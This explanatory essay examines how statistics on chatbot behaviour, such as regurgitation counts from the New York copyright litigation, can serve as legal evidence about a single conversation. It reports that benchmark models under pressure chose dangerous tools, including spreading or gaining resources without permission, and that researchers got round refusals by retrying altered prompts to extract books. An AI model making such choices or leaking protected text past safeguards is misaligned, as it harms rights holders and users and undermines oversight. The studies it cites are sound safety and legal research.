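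The first row of the table is the rule of three. The chance of missing an event n times in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an expert who finds nothing can usually rule out only rates above 3/n. If he holds 1,000 conversations about painkillers and sees no dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among 10 million conversations a month, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous answers.

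Counting mistakes also matter more when the event is rare. If a program searches 20 million conversations and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, it will raise about 2,000 false alarms. These could easily hide 24 real cases, so somebody with medical knowledge has to read everything the program flags. The program may also miss real cases, which the expert can check for by planting known examples and seeing how many the program finds.

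### Benchmarks that separate propensity from capability

An expert without access to a company's logs may use a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Most benchmarks measure capability, but Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure propensity separately by giving every model the capability. They put models into 5,874 simulated scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that spread or gain resources without permission. The model could choose between safe and dangerous tools. Because the tools were simulated, a model that didn't know how to make a pathogen could still choose the tool for making one. The researchers then added pressure, such as a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy.

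Under pressure, the models chose a dangerous tool in about 47% of scenarios on average, compared with about 19% without pressure. The best model did so in about 10% of scenarios and the worst in 79%.

The 47% rate comes from benchmark scenarios that the researchers wrote to elicit dangerous choices, so it isn't the rate that real users encounter. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an expert has to multiply 47% by the share of tasks that resemble those scenarios. If one task in a million does, the model would make a dangerous choice about once in two million tasks. The differences between models may help a claimant more, since they suggest that a safer design was possible.

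In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as an underlying trait and measure it differently. In an ordinary capability test, more ability always improves the chance of success, but too much or too little caution can spoil a task. They therefore model the chance of success by combining a rising curve and a falling one, with an ideal band between them. When they pushed a trait up or down in six families of language models, they could measure how far it had moved.

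A trait measured on one benchmark also predicted how the models behaved on tasks the researchers had held back. Combining propensity and capability gave better predictions than using either alone. A lawyer should ask for this kind of check whenever an expert applies a benchmark to a real event. If the result does not predict behaviour on new tasks, it is probably weak evidence about the claimant's conversation.

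### Several measurements of ChatGPT

In the New York copyright litigation, experts tested the same line of products in several ways for regurgitation, meaning output that repeats training text word for word or nearly so. Most of the publicly available figures, including those from experiments by OpenAI's opponents, come from two briefs that OpenAI filed on September 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns the news publishers' articles. OpenAI's second memorandum of that title concerns 212 books by members of a separate group of claimants, which includes the Authors Guild and well-known novelists.

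| Measurement | Result reported by OpenAI | Rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for news articles | 24 verbatim passages | 1.2 per million conversations (0.8 to 1.8) |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | None in over 68,000 outputs | Below 44 per million outputs |
| Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of an article's content | None for ordinary use |
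| Over 250 million prompts by the publishers' experts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles | None for ordinary use |
| Search of the same 20 million conversations for books | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages | 0.7 per million conversations (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Authors' search of 108 million conversations for books | 31 passages | 0.3 per million conversations (0.2 to 0.4) |

The publishers' experts also searched real conversations. OpenAI gives their rates as 1.1 per million for The New York Times and the Daily News group, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for The Intercept. Each expert looked for different articles, so their rates can be added. The total is 1.4 per million, close to the 1.2 that OpenAI's expert found.

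These figures are not perfectly comparable. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a case, so its expert must have searched a larger collection. Even so, the two sides seem to disagree very little about how many verbatim passages the available logs contain.

OpenAI's test with 710 articles is less reassuring than it sounds. By the rule of three, finding no copying in 68,000 outputs excludes only rates above about 44 per million. The test also produced nearly 100 outputs for each article, and whether these contain copying depends largely on whether ChatGPT has memorised that article. To estimate how many articles it has memorised, the expert should therefore treat the test as a sample of 710. By the rule of three, such prompts could then readily bring out up to 0.4% of articles. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, according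 to PPC Land, so that could be about 45,000 of them.

The adversarial test used many more prompts per article but covered only 19 articles, one from each outlet. An average of 2.3% could mean that ChatGPT reproduced a few words from every article, or that it reproduced 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. The difference would matter to a publisher, so the expert should report the result for each article.

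Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used GPT models that the public cannot access and settings available only through OpenAI's service for developers. According to OpenAI, they extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' articles and, where they succeeded, got less than 4.4% of the article on average. If the articles were equally long, that would be about 0.1% of all the text.

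A small percentage of a huge collection can be a large number. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of that is about 157,000. The percentage also depends on which articles it covers. Two-thirds of the Times articles appeared before 1981, and a model is less likely to have memorised an old sports result than a famous investigation that other websites quoted repeatedly. A publisher with a well-known recent article should want a figure for similar articles.

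These experiments are much stronger evidence of capability than the logs but much weaker evidence of propensity, because hardly any reader tries hundreds of prompts to recover a few sentences of an article. The 24 passages come from real users, so they are a better starting point for estimating the rate in ordinary use.

### Conversations, replies and totals

OpenAI divides its 24 passages by the number of conversations, 20 million, but says elsewhere that those conversations contained 95 million outputs. Dividing by outputs gives a rate of about 0.25 per million, which is the figure to compare with the test of 68,000 outputs. At that rate, an expert who examined 68,000 ordinary outputs would have about a 98% chance of finding no such passages.

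Counting only relevant conversations raises the rate. If OpenAI was right that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the publishers' claims, fewer than 2,000 conversations were relevant, and 24 verbatim passages among them would be a rate of more than 1.2%. That is over 10,000 times the rate in OpenAI's brief, which was based on the same 24 passages. OpenAI made the estimate before it handed over the logs, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it comes closer to measuring how often ChatGPT copies an article when a user asks about something the article covers, which is what a publisher would want to know.

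The publishers can also multiply the rate by the number of conversations OpenAI has stored. Anderson Kill, a law firm, refers to "billions" of logs, while News Plaintiffs refer to tens of billions. The higher figure is more reliable because OpenAI gave it to the court in 2025. The lower one is probably a looser description of the same logs.

At 1.2 per million, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages (interval roughly 8,000 to 18,000). This assumes that the sample represents all the stored conversations, which is doubtful because the sample covers only December 2022 to November 2024.

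OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that copying is extremely rare, and the publishers that it has probably happened thousands of times. Which fact matters more depends on how much harm each case does. Twelve thousand dangerous doses would be a public health disaster, while the same number of short newspaper quotations might cost the publishers very little.

The passages in the logs were short. OpenAI reports that the longest verbatim passage from a news article was 29 words in one analysis and 43 in another. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122.

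Their length matters for OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how copying affects the market for the original. OpenAI relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to show short extracts from the books it had scanned. The court accepted that authors might lose some sales because of the extracts but looked for a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market. OpenAI points out that the authors' experts in that case had extracted 16% of a book, much more than the average of 4.4% here.

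A reader who gets 30 words of a 1970s article is unlikely to cancel a subscription because of it, so the low rate and short passages help OpenAI on this point. But the publishers also argue that chatbots replace visits to their websites by answering readers' questions, whether or not they copy any sentences. Counting verbatim passages cannot settle whether that is true. According to PPC Land, the publishers cite Microsoft's records, which show that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to their sites less often than users of its Bing search engine. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less.

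The publishers' claims about web searches involve yet another kind of event. When ChatGPT looks something up, it may copy text from a website to prepare its answer, and the publishers count those internal copies even if none of the text reaches the user. OpenAI replies that in over 96% of the alleged cases it received only a short extract from Bing's search results and never requested the article. An expert who searched only ChatGPT's answers would miss all the disputed copying.

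### Why Copilot's two figures cannot be compared

Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, handed over 8.2 million Copilot conversations. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of them, about 1 in 138, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had used to prepare its answers. Microsoft reported that only 24 responses passed a stricter test, a rate of about 3 per million conversations.

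It would be natural to conclude that nearly all the news matches disappear under the stricter test. But that test was for books. The 24 responses contained at least 30 words matching one of the 212 books in the litigation, and only 10 of the books had any match. Microsoft changed both the length of the match and the kind of text, so the comparison can't show how many of the 59,545 conversations contained longer passages from the news. (It is also a coincidence that OpenAI's expert found 24 passages in the ChatGPT logs.)

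A match of 16 words may prove very little, since it could be either a politician's quotation that appeared in every newspaper or the opening of a longer copied passage. The publishers use a more demanding test to show that OpenAI and Microsoft copied a whole article. The Times and the Daily News group remove quotations, then require both a shared sequence of 16 words and 80% of the article's three-word sequences to appear in the companies' copy. An expert could remove quotations from the Copilot conversations too, and then report how many matches of 16, 30, 50 and 100 words remain.

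An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting looked for more than short matches and found 51 instances that Microsoft described as "substantial overlap". That is about 6 per million, far below 1 in 138, but the count covers only one publisher.

Microsoft selected the 8.2 million conversations because they mentioned the publishers' websites. It argues that these conversations were more likely than others to contain copying, so the few matches are strong evidence in its favour. That argument is reasonable for news, though it also means that the rate of 1 in 138 can't be assumed to hold for all Copilot conversations. The argument is much weaker for books, because somebody who mentions a newspaper's website is no more likely than anyone else to be asking for a passage from a novel, and may be less likely.

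Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) says the authors found "virtually no examples" of real outputs matching their books. To test that claim, an expert would need a sample of conversations, either chosen at random or selected because users mentioned books.

### Missing conversations and later filters

The publishers mainly object that OpenAI's figure comes from a sample that does not represent what ChatGPT's users did. Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from the version for large businesses. The publishers also object that OpenAI deleted or replaced conversations after they had agreed on the sample. News Plaintiffs say that redactions still covered their names and web addresses in the later version, which made it harder for their experts to search. A redaction in the middle of a copied passage can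 also hide the passage from a program that looks for an unbroken run of words.

These errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. For the true overall rate to be 1 in 10,000 with a tenth of all conversations missing, the missing conversations would need a rate of about 1 in 1,000, more than 800 times the rate in the sample. Users who delete their chats may well be hiding something, but a difference that large is hard to believe. A smaller difference is quite plausible and could double the publishers' estimate of the total. The objection is therefore much stronger against any precise figure OpenAI gives than against its general claim that copying is rare.

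The publishers' complaint about web searches may be more serious. They say the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up their articles, and ChatGPT may be more likely to repeat text it has just retrieved than text it learned in training. Suppose it copies a passage in 20 of every million conversations with a web search and in 0.2 of every million others. If searches make up 5% of the sample, the measured rate will be about 1.2 per million. If they make up 10% of all conversations, the true rate will be about 2.2 per million. An expert can correct this error by measuring the two groups separately and weighting each by its share of all conversations, if OpenAI can say how common web searches were.

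The measured rate also depends on OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI explains that a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data, so the company removes duplicates before training. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As a last resort, it uses a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The list contains the sequences that OpenAI's tests found the model most likely to repeat, because checking every answer against all the training data would take too long.

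The rate in the logs measures how often copied text got past these safeguards, so it is the right evidence for a claim about what users received. Because the safeguards can block copied text, a low rate does not prove that the underlying model has memorised little. For a claim about the period before OpenAI added the filter, the rate must come from that period.

All 88 million of the additional conversations reportedly date from before the filter, and News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had gathered 78 million of them by June 2023. OpenAI says that the parties' first expert reports identified only 68 cases of copying in the combined collection of 108 million. If these include the 24 from the sample of 20 million, the additional conversations contain at most 44, or about 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the sample, although one would expect more copying before the filter.

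This does not prove that the filter failed or was unnecessary. The older conversations contain no web searches, and the experts may have used different tests or searched some collections less thoroughly. To learn what the filter achieved, an expert should run the same search on conversations from just before and just after OpenAI introduced it, and check that OpenAI did not change the model at the same time. Alternatively, he could rule out the effect of a model change by running the same prompts through one version of the model with the filter on and off.

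News Plaintiffs also describe an internal OpenAI project called Giraffe, in which the company built tools to search for regurgitation and ran evaluations in May and June 2023, before the Times sued. The results do not appear in the public version of the court papers. They could be evidence of what the company knew at the time, as well as of the true rate. In a product liability case, the equivalent would be an internal count of dangerous doses made before the claimant took his dose.

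### Extracting whole books

Researchers outside the litigation have recovered much longer passages than anyone found in the logs. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Like Jones and colleagues, they used the model's token probabilities, so they did not have to generate any answers.

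Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had at least a 50% chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Even a 50% chance requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token. The same model had memorised only about 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Most of the books in the study were more like *Sandman Slim* than Harry Potter, so an average for all books would describe neither of them well.

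Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with commercial chatbots, which have safeguards. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If it continued correctly, they kept asking for more. When a model refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal? |
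|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

The percentages are based on long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The table is not a fair ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each of the four models, and newer models have since replaced all of them. It does show that a commercial product can contain nearly a whole book despite its safeguards.

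OpenAI's brief in the authors' case gives a much smaller figure. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest continuous passage the authors' expert could extract was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. But that figure covers only the longest single passage, while Ahmed and colleagues added up all the long passages they recovered. If a model reproduced 50 separate passages of 1,000 words, the first method would count 1,000 words and the second 50,000. The experiments also covered different models, since GPT-4.1 is not among those in dispute in New York.

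A court can learn little from these studies about how often ordinary users receive text from a book. They are more useful in a claim like GEMA's, where the alleged infringement is the memorised copy itself. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) argues that the New York court should judge the defendants' use of the works by outputs "under realistic conditions". He supports neither side, though he regards training as highly transformative, meaning it serves a very different purpose from the original works. In his view, copying is generally fair if it neither brings the author's expression to a new audience nor significantly harms the market.

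His argument is persuasive where the question is what the public receives, because anyone who needs part of a book to start with, and must keep prompting a chatbot for the rest, can read the book more easily some other way. OpenAI similarly objects that the publishers' experts needed copies of the articles to write their prompts.

But a court can't decide which conditions are realistic just by imagining a typical user. The publishers' brief lists custom versions of ChatGPT with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", according to PPC Land. People who use these tools are real users too, and may want exactly the text that the publishers sell. A court should ask how many people use the tools and how often they get an article, then include them in the rate in proportion to their numbers. Similarly, few users of a chatbot that gives medical advice may write prompts that draw out a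 dangerous dose, but the company should not leave them out of the count because they are unusual.

### The motions for summary judgment

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft want him to rule that training on the works was fair use. The US Department of Justice had filed a statement supporting OpenAI on that question the day before. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the companies copied its work on a large scale to build commercial substitutes. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs filed their own motion for a ruling that the companies infringed their copyrights by pirating books and copying them for training.

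In this part of their motion, the news publishers asked for judgment against Microsoft only. PPC Land explains that they did not seek judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers because they think the court must first decide whether to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs.

A judge can grant summary judgment only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome, and must interpret the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion. The experts' counts of verbatim passages in the logs are so similar that there may be no genuine dispute about the number. There could be one about whether the logs represent ordinary use, but only if the publishers can show that a fairer sample might change the result. A rate of 3 per million instead of 1.2 might make no difference to whether the use was fair.

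OpenAI filed its opposition to the publishers' motion on October 23. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), published the next day, reports that OpenAI again relied on the 24 cases and that the court had not yet ruled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) lists November 6 as the due date for the final briefs.

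## Using a general pattern to prove one event

A court that accepts an expert's rate still has to decide what happened in one conversation. If the man with liver damage has no log, he may want to use the chatbot's known tendency to recommend dangerous doses as evidence that it recommended one to him. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such general evidence can prove a particular event, and US courts have rules about when a jury may hear it.

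### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him, with no other evidence against him. The probability that he sneaked in is 50.1%, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof, yet most people think it would be unjust to make him pay. On the same evidence, the organisers could win against each of the other 999 spectators and collect 1,000 ticket prices when only 501 people owed one.

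The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided a real case like this in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning, a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on that street and had scheduled a bus on the route at that hour. The court held that a jury could not find against the company, because a private or chartered bus might have used the street. Even if the "mathematical chances" favoured Smith, she needed evidence that could produce an "actual belief" that the bus was Rapid Transit's.

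In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the law professor Laurence Tribe describes a puzzle in which a blue bus runs someone down and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Most courts would not hold the company liable on that figure alone. But Enoch, Spectre and Fisher point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) that courts will accept an eyewitness who recognises the company's bus, even if she is right only about 70% of the time. The proof paradox is that courts reject statistics but accept testimony that is no more reliable, and sometimes less.

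Tribe thought the result in Betty Smith's case was sensible if it means that a claimant must either offer some individual evidence or adequately explain why he has none. The exception for claimants who can explain the lack of evidence could matter a good deal in chatbot cases. A claimant has a better explanation if the company deleted his chat log on a 30-day schedule than if he deleted it himself.

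### Four explanations, tested on a lost conversation

Most disputed outputs are far rarer than blue buses, but a bad update can raise the rate above 50%. Suppose for one week a mistake in the pharmacy's system prompt made its chatbot give a dangerous dose in 80% of its answers about the painkiller. The man can prove he asked about it that week, but he had a fever and cannot remember the answer, and no log survives.

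Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses causation to explain the paradox. In her example, a taxi forces a woman off the road in a town where six out of ten taxis belong to the Red Cab company. That proportion has no causal connection with the accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain what he saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them caused the accident. Thomson argues that people want this kind of causal connection, not just a higher probability. Statistics can sometimes provide it. If an employer's workforce differs greatly in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

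The man's evidence meets Thomson's test better than the blue bus figure does, because the faulty system prompt would explain both the expert's results and a dangerous answer to the man. But one answer in five was safe despite the prompt, so his case still depends partly on luck. Thomson suggests that it is wrong to invite others to rely on a claim without something close to a guarantee that it is true, if a mistake would seriously harm them. A blood test showing that he took the unusual dose would help, since the chatbot's advice would explain why he took it.

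Enoch and his co-authors ask whether a court's belief is sensitive, meaning that the court would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably not have named this one, but the market shares would have been the same. The 80% figure has the same weakness as the market shares, because the expert's results, and a verdict based on them, would have been the same had the chatbot given the man a safe answer. A message the man sent a friend that evening, quoting the dose, is better evidence because he probably would not have sent it after a safe answer.

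Enoch and colleagues do not think sensitivity alone justifies sacrificing accuracy, so they base their practical argument on incentives. If 98% of spectators are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, a spectator has little reason to buy a ticket, since he faces conviction either way. This argument is weaker against a chatbot company. Unlike a single spectator, who can barely affect the proportion of gatecrashers, a company can reduce how often its chatbot gives dangerous doses, and liability based on that rate would encourage it to do so. Enoch and colleagues accept that organisations face more complicated incentives, and that where the incentive argument fails, their account gives courts no reason to distrust statistics.

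The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a court often cannot tell whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding the fact in dispute. The message to the friend is sensitive if the man was honest, but not if he was already planning a false claim. Smith instead proposes a test he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. When an eyewitness names the wrong company, there must be a reason, such as a lie or a misleading logo, but no special explanation is needed when a company with a tenth of the buses causes the accident.

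This test suits language models, which choose their words partly at random. If the man was among the 20% who got a safe answer, nothing unusual happened. If the company's log shows a dangerous dose that he never received, someone altered the log or the logging software failed. However, a clear memory of the dose could give normic support to a claim that is still improbable, because such answers are very rare and some people lie. Smith recognises that a claim can have one kind of support without the other, and suggests that courts may need a standard of probability as well.

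He also accepts that his test would block a conviction based only on a DNA match from a database search, since a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if DNA evidence fails the test, so does virtually every other kind of trial evidence. Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* and concludes that normic support does not solve the paradox.

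A fourth explanation, from the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that legal proof requires knowledge. Jurors in a civil case must know that the claim is probably true, and they cannot know this while they have to take seriously the possibility that the case is an exception to the general pattern. On this view the 80% figure is not enough, because the man may have got a safe answer. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues for rejecting the theory. It depends on a moral duty to keep such exceptions in mind, which is easiest to accept when the exception is a person whom others might judge by his race. It is less clear that jurors owe this duty to a company whose software is under discussion.

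Other writers doubt there is a real difference to explain. Frederick Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) treats the puzzle as one about generalisation, which means applying what is usually true of a group to one of its members, as insurers do with teenage drivers. An eyewitness also belongs to a group of witnesses who are right a certain proportion of the time. Even a log is trusted by a court partly because such records are usually accurate. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that even if there are reasons other than accuracy to distrust beliefs based on statistics, statistics are not automatically insufficient for legal responsibility.

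Ross (2021) argues more narrowly in *Justice in epistemic gaps* that refusing liability can be a serious injustice to the victim when no evidence distinguishes between several possible wrongdoers. Suppose the man asked two chatbots the same question, wrote down a dangerous dose, and cannot remember which one gave it. If one chatbot gives that dose four times as often as the other, there is an 80% chance that it gave him the dose. Ross's argument is strong here because one of the two certainly did. It is weaker in the case of the faulty system prompt, where he may have received a safe answer.

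Whichever theory a court prefers, the statistic has to concern the alleged event. In a later article, *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021), Schauer points out that real lawsuits start from a specified allegation, while the gatecrasher example does not. The man must say which chatbot he used, roughly when, and what it allegedly told him. A finding that 80% of the chatbot's medical answers broke some safety rule would not mean that 80% of people who asked about the painkiller got a dangerous dose.

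### When the only evidence is the user's word

More often, the user remembers the answer and the company denies that its chatbot gave it. Suppose that a million users have had conversations like his, and that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 100,000. Ten users receive a dangerous dose and all ten report it, while five users who received safe answers invent a report. If the court knows nothing else about a particular report, the chance that it is true is 10 out of 15, or 67%. If the rate were 1 in a million, only one of six reports would be true, so the chance would be 17%.

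| Rate of dangerous doses | True reports | Invented reports | Chance that a bare report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 17% |

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the claimant's report raises the chance that he received the dose from 0.001% to 67%. A company therefore can't refute a claimant just by showing that its chatbot almost never gives such answers.

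The least reliable number is the five people assumed to invent reports. Nobody has counted them, and there might be more after newspapers cover a large award. If 20 people invent reports, the chance that a report is true, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, falls from 67% to 33%. It also falls if some real victims never complain. If only five of the ten come forward and the number of invented reports stays at five, the chance is 50%, and a claimant with no other evidence loses because he bears the burden of proof.

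Even modest individual evidence can make up for a low rate. Suppose that people who really received the dose are ten times as likely to have messaged a friend about it that day as people who invented the story. At a rate of 1 in a million, the odds that a report is true without other evidence are 1 to 5. The message raises them to 10 to 5, a probability of 67%. The man may therefore gain more from searching his phone than from paying an expert for a more precise rate.

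If courts decided every case on the numbers alone, a company whose chatbot erred once in 100,000 conversations would lose all 15 cases, five of them to liars. A company whose chatbot erred once in a million would win all six, including the one against a user it had injured. Schauer's chapter describes the statistician's solution of multiplying the damages by the probability. Each of the 15 claimants would receive two-thirds of his loss. If their losses were equal, the company would pay the right total, but the liars would get a third of it. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* notes that courts, with rare exceptions, award all of the damages or nothing.

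### Rule 404 and the character of a machine

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a party from using a person's character or other wrongs to show that he acted the same way on a particular occasion. In *Reyes v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1979), a train ran over a man who was lying on the tracks at night. The railroad wanted to use his four convictions for public drunkenness to show that he was drunk that night. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it could not.

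A court would probably admit evidence of a chatbot's propensity without treating it as character evidence. Rule 404 refers to a "person", and courts have long taken this approach to evidence of how products behaved on other occasions. The two kinds of evidence are still similar, since both rely on past behaviour to suggest what happened on one occasion. Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence can be seen as a kind of statistical evidence about one person.

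Some reasons for the rule against character evidence do not apply well to machines. Enoch and colleagues adopt the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument that such evidence weakens deterrence, because a man with a bad record has less reason to obey the law if his record will help convict him anyway. A chatbot does not consider the company's legal record before recommending a dangerous dose. Another reason for the rule is that jurors may give past conduct too much weight. This concern does apply to machines, perhaps especially to software that talks like a person and so seems to have a settled character.

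The rule clearly protects the people in the case, and courts have often applied it to companies. A claimant generally can't argue that OpenAI was careless with one release and so must have been careless with another. The company likewise can't argue that the claimant is the sort of person who brings false claims and so must have invented this one. If the claimant testifies, though, Rule 608 may let the company ask about past lies to challenge his truthfulness.

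Rule 404 allows evidence of other acts for different purposes, such as showing knowledge or identity. Rule 406 also permits evidence of a person's habit or an organisation's routine practice to prove what happened on a particular occasion. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is far too rare to count as a routine. The company might make better use of this rule if its software automatically added the correct maximum dose to every answer about the painkiller, because it could offer that practice as evidence that the man saw the warning too.

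### Similar incidents

In product cases, the main test for admitting evidence of other incidents is whether they happened in substantially similar circumstances. The judge decides this before the jury hears about them. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a helicopter crash case, the Tenth Circuit explained that the required similarity depends on what the evidence is for. The match must be close if a claimant offers other incidents to prove that a product was dangerous, but it can be looser if he offers them only to show that the maker had notice of a possible defect.

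Suppose the pharmacy received 30 complaints about dangerous doses before the man used its chatbot. The complaints can show that the pharmacy had notice of a possible problem even if some were mistaken, because a careful company would have investigated them. The rule against hearsay does not exclude them for this purpose, because they are not being used to prove that their contents are true. The man would usually need logs or the users' own testimony to prove that the chatbot gave those 30 users dangerous doses.

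If he can prove those incidents, they also help to show a defect, because they establish that the product can fail this way and suggest that the failure was not a freak event. They are still weak evidence that it happened to him, so a judge may admit them to prove notice or defect and tell the jury not to treat them as proof that he received the dose. Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude them if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs their value as evidence.

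A pattern can be much stronger evidence of an event when the details match. Suppose several other users reported that the chatbot told them to take eleven tablets at breakfast "because the liver rests overnight". If the man repeated that odd explanation to his doctor before any of their reports became public, he probably didn't make it up. In Thomson's terms, a shared fault in the chatbot would explain all the reports, including his.

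*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a case about car software, shows how general and individual evidence can work together. In 2007 Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger. Her software expert gave general evidence that faults in the car's throttle system could make it accelerate without leaving a record of the error. Long skid marks on the road provided evidence about this particular crash, supporting her account that she had tried to stop. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation.

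Driver-assistance software has led to a dispute about notice, meaning whether the manufacturer knew of a problem. In 2019 Jeremy Banner died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove under a truck crossing the road. Joshua Brown had died in a similar crash in 2016. In 2023 a Florida judge called the two crashes "eerily similar" and allowed Banner's family to seek punitive damages, partly because the earlier crash suggested that Tesla had notice. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2025. Investigators had established from the car's data that Autopilot was on, so the family did not need Brown's crash to prove it.

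The cars in those crashes also used different Autopilot hardware. That difference matters a great deal if the claimant wants to prove that the later version had the same defect, but less if he only wants to show that the company knew of a danger. This problem arises more often with chatbots because a company can update them within days. Thirty dangerous answers from the March version are weak evidence about the April version if the company changed the model, the system prompt and the filter in between.

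Earlier incidents can remain relevant after an update. If the dangerous answers came from a faulty drug database and the update changed only the chatbot's tone, the old incidents are still similar in the relevant respect. An expert can check by asking both versions the same questions many times. If both give dangerous doses at nearly the same rate, the claimant has a good argument that the fault survived. If the rate falls from 30 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, the old complaints may still prove that the company knew of the danger, but they may also help the company show that it had largely fixed the problem. Incidents after the man's injury can't prove what the company knew beforehand, though they may help prove a defect if the product had not changed.

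### Re-creations and expert opinions

A lawyer may want to show the jury the chatbot giving a dangerous answer. Courts require such a demonstration to closely match the original conditions if it is meant to re-create the disputed event, but not if it illustrates a general principle and jurors will not mistake it for a re-creation.

In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), a driver claimed that part of her car's steering had broken and caused her to crash. General Motors wanted to show films of a test car with the part disconnected. The trial judge excluded them because the test differed too much from the accident, and the First Circuit agreed. The company said the films only illustrated general principles, but the appeals court thought that jurors could easily see the films as a re-enactment.

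A video of the pharmacy's chatbot recommending a dangerous dose would be just as vivid. If the expert recorded 10,000 conversations and showed only the worst, the jury should know about the other 9,999. The company could mislead the jury in the opposite way by asking its chatbot about the painkiller live in court, since a rare fault would almost certainly not appear.

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert with a well-designed test may meet these conditions when testifying about how often a chatbot gives dangerous doses, but not when testifying that it gave one to this man.

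The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), after a tyre blew out on a minivan and a passenger died. An expert examined the tyre by sight and touch for four signs of misuse. He reasoned that unless he found at least two of them, a defect had probably caused the blowout. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his opinion. The issue was whether this method could reliably show why this tyre had failed, not whether experts can ever learn something by examining tyres.

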